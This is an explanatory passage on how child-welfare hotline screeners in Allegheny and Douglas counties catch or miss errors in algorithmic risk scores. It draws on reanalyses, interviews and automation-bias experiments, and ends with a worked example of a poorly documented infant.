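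The researchers explain the first coefficient by suggesting that the fault was not random and that the families it affected were in more danger than even their assessed scores indicated. The alternative, that showing a screener a wrongly low score makes an investigation more likely, is hard to believe. The second coefficient supports the researchers' explanation. But this difference in danger also means that the comparison cannot isolate the influence of the low score. If a low score discouraged some investigations, the greater danger in these families could have hidden the effect.

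The estimates for missing flags do suggest such an effect. Among comparable referrals that should have had a flag, the odds of an investigation were about 20% lower when the flag was missing (coefficient −0.220, interval −0.364 to −0.077). The researchers add this coefficient to the 0.530 for low scores, because 86% of the referrals with a missing flag also had a score that was too low. The sum is 0.31, or odds about 1.4 times those of correctly scored referrals, and they conclude that screeners avoided errors of omission.

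That conclusion is reasonable for the group as a whole, but the sum includes both the extra danger in these families and any effect of the missing flag. The −0.220 is closer to the flag's own effect and suggests that some referrals weren't investigated because the flag was missing. The raw rates show no such gap, so the effect was probably modest if it existed. Still, if screeners sent 77% of the 1,958 unflagged referrals for investigation, they closed about 450. If they had seen the flag, they would have had to document an override to close each of those, and nobody knows how many decisions that would have changed.

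### Scores and flags that were too high

Screeners showed less sign of correcting scores that were too high. Screeners who recognised these errors should have investigated overestimated cases less often than correctly scored cases with the same displayed score, because the overestimated families had lower assessed risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners did this only in the highest-scoring group. In the other groups, they investigated both kinds of case about equally often.

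According to the 2020 paper, screeners and supervisors sent 66% of all mandatory-flag referrals for investigation, and 57% of those flagged by mistake. The lower rate for mistaken flags suggests that staff resisted some of them, even though closing a flagged referral required a supervisor's approval.

The nine-point difference may also be due to chance. The 2020 paper gives no count of mistaken flags, but the reanalysis had only 41. With 41 cases, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, a range that includes 66%.

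The reanalysis again compares referrals with the same assessed score. When the shown score was too high, the odds of an investigation were about 1.2 times as high as when it was correct (coefficient 0.174). These investigations were no less likely to lead to services or a reopened case, so the researchers conclude that the decisions may have been justified. But the increase was largest for families with low assessed scores, which the researchers acknowledge might indicate some automation bias. In a more flexible model, screeners also became more likely to investigate as the overestimate grew, while the share of investigations that led to services stayed about the same. The data included few large overestimates, so the model's estimates for them are imprecise.

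For mistaken flags, the combined coefficient was 0.895, so the estimated odds of investigation were about 2.4 times those for a correctly scored referral with no flag. The *p*-value was 0.02, meaning a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time if wrong flags had no effect. This result missed the 0.01 threshold that De-Arteaga and colleagues had chosen, though many researchers would accept it as statistically significant.

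Investigations that followed a mistaken flag also seemed less likely to end in services or a reopened case. The coefficient was −1.445, with an interval from −2.550 to −0.334, which also did not meet the researchers' threshold. Errors of commission would produce this pattern, with more investigations and a smaller share of them leading to services or a reopened case. The researchers describe it as a slight tendency towards automation bias, and 41 referrals are too few to support a stronger claim.

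The 57% comes from comparing wrong flags with flags in general, and the 2.4 from comparing wrong flags with no flag, so both can be true. Screeners may have resisted wrong flags more than right ones while still following them too often.

De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast their findings with a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Allegheny's screeners seemed to compensate better for scores that understated the danger than for those that overstated it. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that understated scores may be easier to detect, or that staff may care more about avoiding a missed case than an unnecessary investigation.

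### Good decisions without noticing an error

A screener who never looked at the score would investigate worrying families at the same rate whatever number the software displayed, much as Allegheny's staff did with referrals that should have had a flag. In these data, that screener would appear to have corrected the score's errors, so the decisions alone don't show whether a screener spotted a suspicious score or had already decided.

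Many screeners probably had a view of the family before they saw the score, since the county required them to rate risk and safety first. More than 60% of those surveyed rarely or never searched the records again after seeing a high score. Their main reasons were that they had already searched them or that the score was based on the same data. A screener working this way could read a family's full history, decide to investigate and pay little attention to a score of 6.

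For part of the study period, some staff sorted calls before they had a score. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners began dividing referrals into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious in late 2017, when staff were on leave and call volumes were rising. They sometimes ran the score a week or two later and found that a referral they had labeled probably not serious was high-risk. County managers discovered the practice partly by luck and later introduced monitoring.

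Screeners as a group paid some attention to the tool. In the reanalysis, the screen-in rate for referrals that did not require a flag fell from 61% to 49% after the launch, while the rate for referrals that required one rose from 65% to 77%. No similar shift occurred between 2015 and the first half of 2016, so the tool probably caused at least part of the change. The rise is puzzling because the software displayed no flag on most of the referrals that required one. The researchers suggest that many of these referrals were still shown with fairly high scores, and that screeners may have learned from the tool to give more weight to a family's history. If they did, the tool changed how they read the files as well as how they responded to a particular score.

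Many of the errors were too small to notice easily. A screener who sees 13 instead of 14 has no reason to suspect a fault, and correcting the score would seldom change the decision. These cases count as wrong scores in the analysis, but they don't test whether a screener can catch a serious error.

A more difficult problem is that the affected families differed from the rest in ways that might also have influenced the screener. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that they differed by training two models to predict the size of each error from the other data on the referral. Both did substantially better than guessing. One way to check whether these differences mattered would be to look at how screeners treated similar families before the tool existed. But neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so they couldn't identify which of the earlier families it would have affected.

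The main results kept the same direction when the researchers tried several other models. Their diagnostics showed that the original regression did not fully describe the data, since the relationship between scores and decisions varied across the scale. If screeners knew something about the affected families that the data omit, using a different model can't remove the resulting bias.

In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differed from the model's own assessed score, which may itself be a poor guide to harm. A screener who closed a referral with a shown score of 8 and an assessed score of 16 went against the model's assessment, but may have been right about the child. The data on services offer a partial check because they don't depend directly on the score, but they exist only for families that the county investigated, and they record a caseworker's judgement that a family needed help.

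Frequent overrides are also weak evidence that screeners detected errors. Staff closed about a third of flagged referrals in the 2020 paper, but only about 4% of the flags in the reanalysis were mistaken, so most of those overrides must have rejected flags that the software had calculated correctly. The county says staff overrode flags because many of the children were older and the allegations did not seem like abuse or neglect to them. It argues that these children still faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-harm.

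Allegheny's screeners could also still consult the correct records, which would not be possible everywhere. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the good results. They also wonder whether screeners might have discovered the false zeros if the tool had displayed its inputs, or might have trusted the summary and stopped checking the original records.

### Race and the fault

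Cheng and Chouldechova found that the fault made shown scores too high more often for white children than for Black children. At the same shown score, screeners were 3.5 percentage points more likely to send a referral for investigation if it was about a Black child than if it was about a white child. After the researchers adjusted for whether the score was too high, too low or correct, the gap was 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. Anyone who compared families by shown score alone could have mistaken an effect of the fault for different treatment by screeners.

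That finding concerns referrals with the same score, and the overall rates still differed. In the reanalysis, screeners sent 62% of referrals involving a Black child for investigation after the launch and 53% of the rest, the same nine-point gap as before the launch. The researchers calculated that if the county had investigated the same number of referrals but chosen those with the highest shown scores, the rates would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points. They found no sign that screeners followed the score more readily for one group than the other, and they attribute the smaller gap under staff decisions to the other information that screeners used. The comparison does not show which set of decisions would have protected more children.

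### Experience and the ability to compensate

When the county launched the tool, many of its screeners had already learned to assess a family from the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people hired later would compensate for errors as well. To test this, Cheng and Chouldechova divided 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 referrals before the launch and 300 after it. The 16 junior screeners had started after the launch and handled at least 300. The researchers classed the other 49 as temporary staff.

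Junior screeners relied on the score slightly more than senior screeners did. After adjustment for the details of the referral, each additional point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points among junior screeners and 0.8 among senior ones. Senior screeners sent more referrals for investigation at almost every score. Given these differences, one might expect wrong scores to have misled junior screeners more often.

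The tests on wrong scores did not bear that out. The researchers had both shown and assessed scores for 14,475 referrals between December 2016 and July 2018. The table gives the difference in screen-in rates, in percentage points, between wrongly and correctly scored referrals with the same shown score, after adjustment for other characteristics:

| Error in the shown score | Senior | Junior | Temporary |
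|---|---|---|---|
| **Too low, no flag shown** | +13.8 | +14.8 | +14.0 |
| **Too high, no flag shown** | −2.0 | +1.7 | −1.5 |
| **Too low, flag shown** | +5.7 | +1.9 | +6.3 |
| **Too high, flag shown** | −5.2 | +1.7 | +1.0 |

For low scores without a flag, the three groups were almost identical, with differences well within chance (*p* = 0.91). All three investigated these families more often than correctly scored families with the same displayed score. For high scores without a flag, none of the groups showed a clear change.

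The groups differ most in the last row. When a flag was present and the score was too high, referrals handled by senior screeners were 5.2 points less likely to lead to an investigation, while the other groups showed no drop. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that senior screeners may have been better at persuading a supervisor to close the referral. But only 1,494 referrals had a flag, and a test of the difference between the groups gave a *p*-value of 0.24, so the data don't establish whether experienced staff had an advantage.

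Like the earlier studies, this one has difficulty separating error correction from ordinary judgement. It compares referrals by shown score, so families whose shown scores were too low had, by definition, higher assessed risk than families correctly given the same score. The three groups received referrals with similar average scores, but supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to more experienced staff. The researchers did not try to measure whether the decisions were good.

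After the repair, screeners' decisions followed the score they saw more closely. Between February and December 2019, each additional point on the score raised the chance of an investigation by 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 percentage points while the fault was present, before any adjustment for the errors. This does not necessarily mean that screeners had come to trust the tool, because accurate scores would match their own reading of the records more often. By then, the county had also introduced a new model with different default recommendations.

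The data also record only the final decision, which a supervisor made after reading the screener's recommendation. If a new screener accepted a wrong score and the supervisor caught the mistake, the referral would count as a correction by the screener. The similar results for the three groups may therefore reflect their supervisors' experience.

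## Why screeners miss errors that call for extra care

To correct a wrong score during a call, a screener has to suspect it, look for conflicting evidence, recognise what that evidence means, and act against the recommendation. Two studies of hotline staff show where screeners fail at these steps. Eiermann and colleagues analysed transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County about five years after the tool's launch. Their sample was small, and only 7 of the 32 calls they watched led to a recommendation made with the tool.

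### Suspecting the score

Officials in Douglas County videotaped 52 meetings soon after they introduced their tool. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 referrals. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score. Each team reviewed the family's history, read the caller's report and discussed the referral. Teams with access then opened the score.

The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored the middle ones. One team that was unsure about a complicated referral opened the score, saw an 8, and found that it only matched their uncertainty. Another worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The teams had to either investigate or close each referral, and a middle score didn't help them choose. The screen also showed the percentage of children placed at each score, which might have helped, but the researchers found no discussion of it in the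 transcripts. Kawakami and colleagues found the same habit in Allegheny County, where staff generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14.

A worker who dismisses a score of 12 as uninformative has no reason to ask whether it should have been 19. A large error can therefore go unnoticed if it moves a family from the top of the scale to the middle.

Eiermann and colleagues also never saw anyone question a score that matched the team's opinion. If the family's file is incomplete, the team and the model may both underestimate the danger, and their agreement will then reassure everyone.

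That leaves staff to suspect a score mainly when it surprises them, which depends on what they expect. In both counties, staff made a game of guessing the score before they looked. They often guessed well, but they relied on partly mistaken ideas about the model. Douglas County's teams expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the model did not use criminal records. Allegheny's staff believed that adding people to a report raised the score. This was true for parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered it.

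Staff had little chance to correct these ideas. Douglas County gave its teams three hours of training, which didn't cover the technical details, and some workers admitted that they had not read the materials. Allegheny County deliberately told its staff little about the model because managers feared that staff would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. One supervisor there ran the score several times and saw it drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. The interface did not show the inputs, so the supervisor could not tell from the screen whether the cause was a fault or an unnoticed change in the records.

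### Looking for evidence that conflicts

A screener who suspects an error needs time to look into it. Douglas County's teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a referral, including about 3 minutes on the family's history and 4.5 on the new report. In Allegheny County, the researchers watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in a total of an hour and a half, or one every six to seven minutes. That is enough time to read a summary but not to check years of records for a wrong entry. One Allegheny screener said staff usually follow the recommendation more "if you're in a hurry".

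Correcting a computer system's mistakes also adds to the workload. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), based on two years of fieldwork at a child-welfare agency, describes caseworkers already short of time and resources doing extra "repair work" when algorithmic tools disrupted their procedures.

It is less clear that hurrying makes people accept wrong advice more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing a computer's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but with so few switches, the researchers could offer only descriptive statistics. The experts' estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry.

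More time helps only if the screener has a useful source to check. Rereading the family's records may expose an error in computing the score, but not a mistake or gap in the records themselves, because the model used the same records.

The caller is often the screener's only independent source for checking the score. But according to De-Arteaga and colleagues, Allegheny County intended the score to help most when the caller's account was insufficient or inconclusive. In those calls, the screener has the least evidence to challenge a wrong score. A supervisor can send a report back so that the screener can ring the caller again, but this takes time and effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to fix the wrong ones when a correction required extra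 effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI.

### Recognising an error

A screener who finds something that conflicts with the score must decide whether it matters. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about research in Allegheny County, quotes a worker who considered a ten-year-old prison term irrelevant to a family's present situation. The worker may have been right about this family, but old records can still help predict placement across thousands of families. The worker had no way to test the judgement during the call.

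When a score conflicted with a Douglas County team's opinion, the team usually looked for a flaw in the score and kept its decision. Eiermann and colleagues sorted the workers' explanations into three kinds: the model relied too much on history, overweighted particular factors such as alcohol, or lacked context. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Another team closed a neglect referral with the same score. A worker on that team argued that the score didn't capture the nuances of parenting and pointed out that nothing in the report suggested the child was malnourished.

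Either team may have been right, but staff could give the same explanations for a correct score. The Douglas County model used only past records, so a worker could say that any high score reflected old history.

Suppose 100 scores conflict with a team's opinion, and 30 of them are wrong and 70 are right. If the team explains away 90% of each kind, it rejects 27 wrong scores and 63 correct ones. It has caught 27 of the 30 errors without showing that it can tell wrong scores from right ones. To show that, it would have to reject a much larger share of the wrong scores than of the correct ones.

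The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In the first, a team had planned to close a referral about physical abuse that lacked important information. After seeing a score of 16, a worker pointed out that the reporter could not rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts, and the team reconsidered. In the second, the team had planned to close a referral alleging sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a worker was no longer comfortable with that plan, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed investigating both together. In both cases, the score led staff to reconsider doubts or gaps they already knew about.

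The researchers also tested whether scores and decisions were related across the referrals and found no clear link (coefficient −0.02, standard error 0.04, *p* = 0.72). Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 0.98 (95% interval roughly 0.91 to 1.06). The researchers took this as confirmation that the scores rarely changed screeners' minds.

The result is also surprising because, if the teams had judged risk much as the model did, high-scoring families would have been investigated more often even if nobody had looked at the scores. The lack of a link between scores and investigations suggests that staff were assessing something different. In Allegheny County, staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they decide mainly on a child's immediate safety, whereas the model forecasts placement over two years. Some thought a long-range forecast had no place in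 the decision. A screener who thinks this way may reject a high score without believing it is wrong, so the rejection does not show that the screener detected an error.

*Examination of Using Structured Decision Making® and Predictive Analytics in Assessing Safety* (Nash, 2017), a report to Los Angeles County's supervisors, discusses Yonatan A., an 11-year-old who died in August 2016, allegedly from abuse or neglect by his mother. Caseworkers had investigated the family four times during his life. Each time, a risk form rated the family at high risk of being reported again, while a separate safety form indicated no imminent danger. Nash concluded that the risk form appeared to have been right, but left open what the agency had done in response. Several workers told his office that they used the forms more often to document decisions they had already made than to make them. The forms were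 used by investigators, not hotline screeners, and the risk form rated the likelihood of another report, not of death.

### Acting on the evidence

A screener can be confident that a high score is wrong and still go along with it. Allegheny's staff found it tedious to close a referral with a mandatory flag, because they had to complete an override and write an explanation. They also knew an internal analytics team discussed the number of overrides at monthly meetings. Nobody had told them what number was acceptable, but some believed they had exceeded it in certain months. Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes agreed with the score against their own judgement.

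Staff may not reliably report how independent they are of the score. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. While the researchers watched, the same screener switched a referral from closure to investigation after seeing a high score, and explained, "I have to recommend it," although the score was below the threshold for a mandatory flag.

Supervisors also felt pressure to close referrals, because caseworkers complained about investigations that seemed unnecessary. One supervisor closed a referral with a score of 13 partly to spare them the work. Neither these complaints nor the fear of too many overrides is evidence about whether the score is correct.

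Screeners also have to explain in writing why they want to close a flagged referral, but not why they agree with a low score. This requirement may discourage them from correcting scores that are too high, and nothing prompts them to recheck scores that are too low.

Staff also learned little from earlier disagreements with the tool. The Allegheny software had a field for comments on a score, but staff rarely received an answer they found useful. Some replies only explained why the score was right, and one worker said there was "no point" in commenting. Several said they discussed odd scores with colleagues less than they used to, and believed they disagreed with the tool less often. Screeners also can't rely on later events to learn of their mistakes, because they may never hear of a family again after closing a referral, and so can make the same mistake for years without finding out.

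### Situations that need extra care

The model scores families using stored records, so a score is most likely to be misleading when those records contain little information about the child's present circumstances.

A family may have little or no record because nothing has happened, or because no agency in the area has dealt with the family, as when the parents have just moved from another state. In Douglas County, a team thought a score of 1 was too low for what the caller had reported and suspected the family simply had no history. When a family has little or no record, staff should treat a low score as only weak evidence of low risk.

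*A recent change in the household* may not have reached any database. In another Douglas County referral, the only old record was a drunk-driving charge, but the caller described drinking and drug use, possibly set off by a divorce. In Allegheny County, staff investigated a family with a low score because the caller raised alarming concerns about a visiting relative, whose presence in the home was not in the data. A change can also make a score too high, for example when a dangerous adult has left. But staff need to be careful with signs of improvement. In one Douglas County report, the parents had been sober for two weeks, a short time to base a decision on.

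*Disputed identities or roles* can attach the wrong history to a child. One Allegheny screener described a high score that seemed to result mainly from including a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff overrode the score. Another recalled a mother with no child-welfare history whose referral became an automatic screen-in once the father was added, because he had children with other people who had long histories. The model does not account for an adult's relationship to the child, so a father who last saw his son 12 years ago can affect the score as much as one who lives with him.

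Mistakes about roles can also lower a score. A Douglas County team noticed that a score seemed to reflect old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight, rather than the new step-parent living with the child. If the step-parent had a worrying record, leaving it out would have made the score too low. In custody disputes, parents who repeatedly report each other add to the count of past referrals, which raises the Allegheny score whether or not the reports are true.

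Allegheny's staff sometimes ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much the score changed. A large difference means the score depends on identifying that person correctly, but it doesn't show which version is right.

*Missing data* can be hard to notice because a score calculated from an incomplete file looks like any other. By contrast, teams in Douglas County knew when the score itself was missing. The software there ran once a day at the close of business, so some referrals that arrived after 5 p.m. had no score, and teams sometimes speculated about what it would have been.

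Finally, the model may leave out *details from the call*. Douglas County's model used nothing from the current report. A team there discussed a child who had been injured in an altercation with their mother. One worker thought the score would have been 1 without the family's several earlier records, because the injury was not an input. The team said it would have assigned the referral for investigation whatever the score. Since 2018, Allegheny's model has included broad types of allegation, such as neglect or substance abuse by a caregiver. These categories don't show how badly a child was hurt, whether the caller saw it happen, or whether the caller has a reason to lie.

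### Why an ordinary-looking score gives no warning

The software places every family on the same scale of 1 to 20, however much or little it has on file. An invented model with one input shows how this hides a gap:

*x* = −3 + 0.4 × (number of past referrals)

predicted chance of placement = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

A family that has never been reported has *x* = −3 and a predicted chance of about 5%. With a full history, a family with five past referrals in another state would have *x* = −1 and a predicted chance of about 27%. But if the local database has none of those referrals, the software treats the unknown history as zero referrals and gives about 5%, the same score as for the family that has never been reported.

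To catch such an error, the screener would need information besides the score, such as how many records the software found or which fields were empty. The tools in Allegheny and Douglas counties did not display this. Allegheny's software refused to score some referrals for lack of information, but a referral that met the minimum could still have serious gaps. An unusual score may make a screener curious, but a 9 or a 12 looks like an average family's score, and the transcripts show that staff tend to pass over it.

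A sibling's higher score can also hide a gap in another child's records. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the screen listed a score for each child but showed the household's highest score most prominently, so staff could easily overlook a newborn with almost no file when an older child had a long one.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is following a machine's output even when available information shows it is wrong. People do this in experiments, but how often depends on who they are and what they are doing. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence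 of the bias, or none. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had little reason to check the advice carefully. Screeners have good reason to check a risk score, but forecasting a child's future is the kind of difficult task in which the bias can be stronger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public. Participants made an identification, received advice from an automated system and could then change their answer. The public switched to wrong advice 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets' training and experience seemed to protect them against bad advice without making them more willing to take good advice. Douglas County's teams were similarly reluctant to take good advice.

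These percentages do not measure how often a screener would accept a wrong score. In the pathology experiment, for example, the 7% is a share of all assessments made with the computer's help, including those in which its advice was correct. The experts must therefore have accepted more than 7% of the wrong advice.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a recent field experiment in child protection. Researchers in Northampton County randomly gave supervisors a risk score for some of 4,752 referrals. Supervisors who had the score arranged more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but did little differently for the rest. This fits the Douglas County finding that staff respond mainly to extreme scores, although the Northampton supervisors acted on them more often than Douglas County staff did. The trial measured the effect of having a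 score, but did not test how supervisors respond to wrong scores, as the research on Allegheny County's faulty scores did.

### Why two checks can fail together

An agency might reason that a model and a screener are two separate checks, so an error is dangerous only if both make it. Suppose the model gives a wrong score for 100 of 1,000 referrals, and screeners working without a score misjudge 10% of all referrals. If their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, they would misjudge 10 of those 100.

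But the 100 are unlikely to be typical referrals. Some have wrong scores because the file is incomplete, and screeners read the same file. Suppose that a screener who never saw the score would miss the problem in 20 of them. Seeing the score may then make matters worse. A screener who reads "3" may not make a second phone call, or may give the benefit of the doubt to an explanation that would otherwise have seemed thin. If this raises the miss rate to 50%, then 50 wrong scores get through:

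without seeing the score: 100 × 20% = 20 missed

after seeing the score: 100 × 50% = 50 missed

The score caused the screener to miss 30 problems they would otherwise have caught. The agency expected 10 problems to get through, but 50 did. Testing the model and the screener separately would not have revealed this, because the screener's miss rate reaches 50% only when they see a wrong score.

A supervisor's review is not an independent check either if the supervisor reads the same file and score, along with the screener's recommendation. All these numbers are invented, and 50% may be much too high for experienced staff. They also cover only referrals with wrong scores, so they leave out mistakes that correct scores help screeners avoid.

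### When most warnings are false

A tool can also weaken detection by raising too many alarms. Staff who repeatedly look into warnings and find nothing may start dismissing all of them, including the correct ones. Two abandoned tools show how far false alarms can outnumber correct ones, though neither tool was built to decide which hotline calls to investigate.

Los Angeles County tested Project AURA, a model built by the software company SAS, on past reports of abuse and neglect. According to Nash's report to the county, quoted in a WitnessLA column, AURA correctly flagged 171 children at the highest risk of abuse but also gave high scores to 3,829 others who were not at risk of such an outcome. A county spokesman gave the same number of false positives to The Imprint's *Uncharted Waters*. *Uncharted Waters* reported that the 171 made up 76% of the cases in which a child died, nearly died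 or suffered severe injury.

precision = 171 ÷ (171 + 3,829) = 4.3%

cases missed = 171 ÷ 0.76 − 171 ≈ 54

A worker who dismissed every AURA warning would have been right about 96% of the time, but would have ignored three-quarters of the children who came to severe harm. According to the WitnessLA column, the county dropped AURA without using it on live cases, so no worker faced that choice. Some of the 3,829 children whose warnings were counted as false may also have suffered abuse that stopped short of severe injury.

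The burden would be heavy at a busy hotline. Staff in LA County screened about 50,000 calls concerning 93,000 children in 2025, according to LA DCFS's *LA County Risk Stratification Model* (2026), a report on the county's current model. If a tool with AURA's precision had flagged 5% of those children, staff would have had to look into 4,650 warnings, of which only about 200 would have been correct.

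Illinois used a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback on live cases. Eckerd Connects, a Florida non-profit, and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology, supplied the tool. According to the Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*, the firms gave a score from 1 to 100 to children who were the subject of an abuse allegation. They scored children after a hotline report, but the scores were meant to direct attention to cases already under way. Miller (2017), in *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program*, quotes an earlier Tribune story that describes the aim as finding the investigations most likely to end in death or serious injury.

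Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) reports that the system overwhelmed caseworkers by rating 4,100 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or injury. If those ratings had been accurate, at least about 3,700 of the children would have died or been injured within two years. The system also missed children who did come to harm. The agency's director told the Tribune that the system "wasn't predicting any of the bad cases" (Associated Press, 2017).

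The developer disputed the criticism. Eckerd's *Response to Chicago Tribune story* points out that the 4,100 warnings were less than 3% of more than 150,000 cases analysed over two years, and that only 369 were in the highest-risk group. The size of the group does not answer the complaint that a stated 90% chance was far from true, though about 170 warnings a month for the whole state may sound manageable.

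Saxena and Guha say both programmes ended because of worse outcomes for families and racial bias. The officials quoted at the time said instead that the tools raised too many false alarms or failed to predict serious harm.

In Illinois, extreme warnings also did not always lead to action. The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *OIG Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes families whom the state referred to private agencies for services at home, even though some of their cases were rated as having a 99% probability of a child's death or serious injury within two years. The vendor later admitted that the wording was "confusing". The inspector general argued that, whether or not such ratings were statistically sound, officials should have asked whether a child needed a court's protection or the family needed more help.

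## When a screener agrees with a score that is too low

A score that is too low can do harm only if staff act on it by closing the referral. Screeners in Allegheny County often but not always sent such referrals for investigation anyway. When staff agree with the low score, the agency usually stops looking at the family until somebody calls again.

### From a low score to a closed referral

The reanalysis of Allegheny's faulty scores suggests that a missing flag makes an investigation slightly less likely, though the evidence is weak.

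A low score may then lead the screener to search less, but this is an inference that no study of a hotline seems to have measured. Allegheny's screeners read the records before they ran the score, so a low score could only reduce later searching, such as a second look at the file or another call to the person who reported. The Colorado trial offers some evidence to the contrary. One member of a team looked up each data source while another took notes, and Grimon and Mills found signs in those notes that the score drew attention to family structure and recent changes in the household. But that result covers referrals in general, and a team that sees a wrongly low score may behave differently.

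In the trial county, teams closed about 70% of referrals. After closing a referral, the agency sometimes sent a family visitor, offered voluntary services or asked the police to go. Otherwise it had no contact with the family, who often never learned that anyone had reported them. *Title 922* of the Kentucky Administrative Regulations requires staff to refer the caller to a community resource if a report doesn't meet the criteria. The caller then has to persuade the family to use it.

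Without a visit, the agency gains no new evidence about the child and may never record the outcome. It has to wait for another report, and nearly half of Allegheny's screened-out children were not reported again within two years.

### What the screener's agreement adds

The Irish Examiner's *Can an algorithm tell when kids are in danger?* describes an Allegheny screener handling a call about a man dying of an overdose in a child's home. The allegation fell short of the legal minimum for sending a caseworker. The screener entered "Low risk" and "No safety threat", and according to the article, the matter might have ended there if the decision had been his alone. A low score would have matched his rating, and his supervisor would have had little reason to question either.

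The model's error is easy to correct until someone closes the referral. If staff send the family for investigation, a caseworker who hasn't seen the score visits the home and can find what the model missed. Closing the referral cancels that visit, which is the agency's last scheduled check.

Closing a referral also adds an entry to the family's file. The next screener may take "screened out" to mean that someone looked into the family and found nothing, although nobody went to the house. This is also an inference. A past investigation did help persuade one Douglas County team to close a referral with a score of 19, but it is unknown whether staff give the same weight to a report that nobody investigated.

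Minnesota offers a partial parallel in Family Assessment, its track for reports that staff consider low-risk. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *The Minnesota Child Maltreatment Fatalities Report*, an advocate's commentary on a study of child deaths, 31 of 59 families with a child-protection history had been on that track at least once before the death, some as many as six times. Staff evidently kept classing some families as low-risk after several reports. However, these families did get a response from the agency, unlike families whose reports are screened out.

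An earlier closure can also help the child. Some models count past referrals, so the next score may be higher, and a screener may notice that people keep calling. Both depend on the agency linking the reports, because otherwise a third report can look like a first. *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, an October 2026 review by the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission, lists a failure to link repeated reports among the common criticisms of the state's intake process.

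### An infant with almost no records

Suppose a neighbour calls about a four-month-old boy. His mother moved from another state last year, and the local databases hold little more than records of his birth and her enrolment in public health insurance. The neighbour says a man moved in three weeks ago and minds the baby while the mother works nights. The neighbour has heard him shouting and the baby crying for long stretches, but knows only his first name. The software gives the referral a score of 3.

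The software is working normally. It has scored a mother and a baby whose files are very short, and it has no data on the man because the screener has not identified him. In this example, an agency in the state where he used to live once confirmed that he had injured a former partner's child. Neither the screener nor the model has access to that finding.

A screener who accepts the 3 could close the referral in minutes. Several checks were available first:

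| Check | How to make it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| **The man's identity** | Ask the caller for his surname, age, workplace or car, then search for him and run the score again | The 3 covers only the mother and baby |
| **His role** | Ask how often he is alone with the baby | It affects the danger and may decide whether the agency can investigate |
| **The size of the file** | Count the records behind the score | A short file is different from a long one with nothing worrying in it |
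| **History elsewhere** | Ask where the adults lived before and contact the agency there | Local databases may omit it |
| **The baby's condition** | Ask whether the caller has seen him or only heard him, and who else has | It is evidence that the model did not use |

The man's role can also matter legally. Kentucky's regulations generally bar the agency from investigating abuse by someone who is not a caretaker, except in cases such as human trafficking or a joint investigation with the police. If the screener records him as a visitor when he looks after the baby every night, the report may not meet the criteria, whatever the score.

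Most of these questions take a minute or two while the neighbour is still on the phone, but an answer from another state could take days. If the screener identifies the man, finds no worrying history and learns that the neighbour saw the baby looking well yesterday, closing the referral may be reasonable. If nobody can identify him, the score still contains no information about the person who prompted the call.

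Allegheny's current rules would help a little. The software preselects closure only when every child is at least 7, so a screener would have to choose closure for a younger child (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Idaho has gone further for high-risk newborns. The state must now investigate within 12 hours any report that a caretaker has abused or neglected one, according to Stateline's *High-profile child deaths spark push for welfare agency transparency* (2026). Legislators passed the law after an infant died despite calls asking the agency to check on him. His parents had convictions for child abuse and had lost their rights to five other children. If an agency uses that kind of history to identify high-risk newborns, it will probably overlook a baby whose family has almost no record.

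If the screener closes the referral, the boy may wait longer than an older child for someone else to report him. In the Colorado trial county, three-quarters of referrals came from people the law requires to report, including school employees, police and medical staff. A four-month-old has no teacher and may see a doctor only at scheduled check-ups, if his mother takes him. The neighbour might call again or assume the agency has dealt with the first report.

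### What can follow a wrong screen-out

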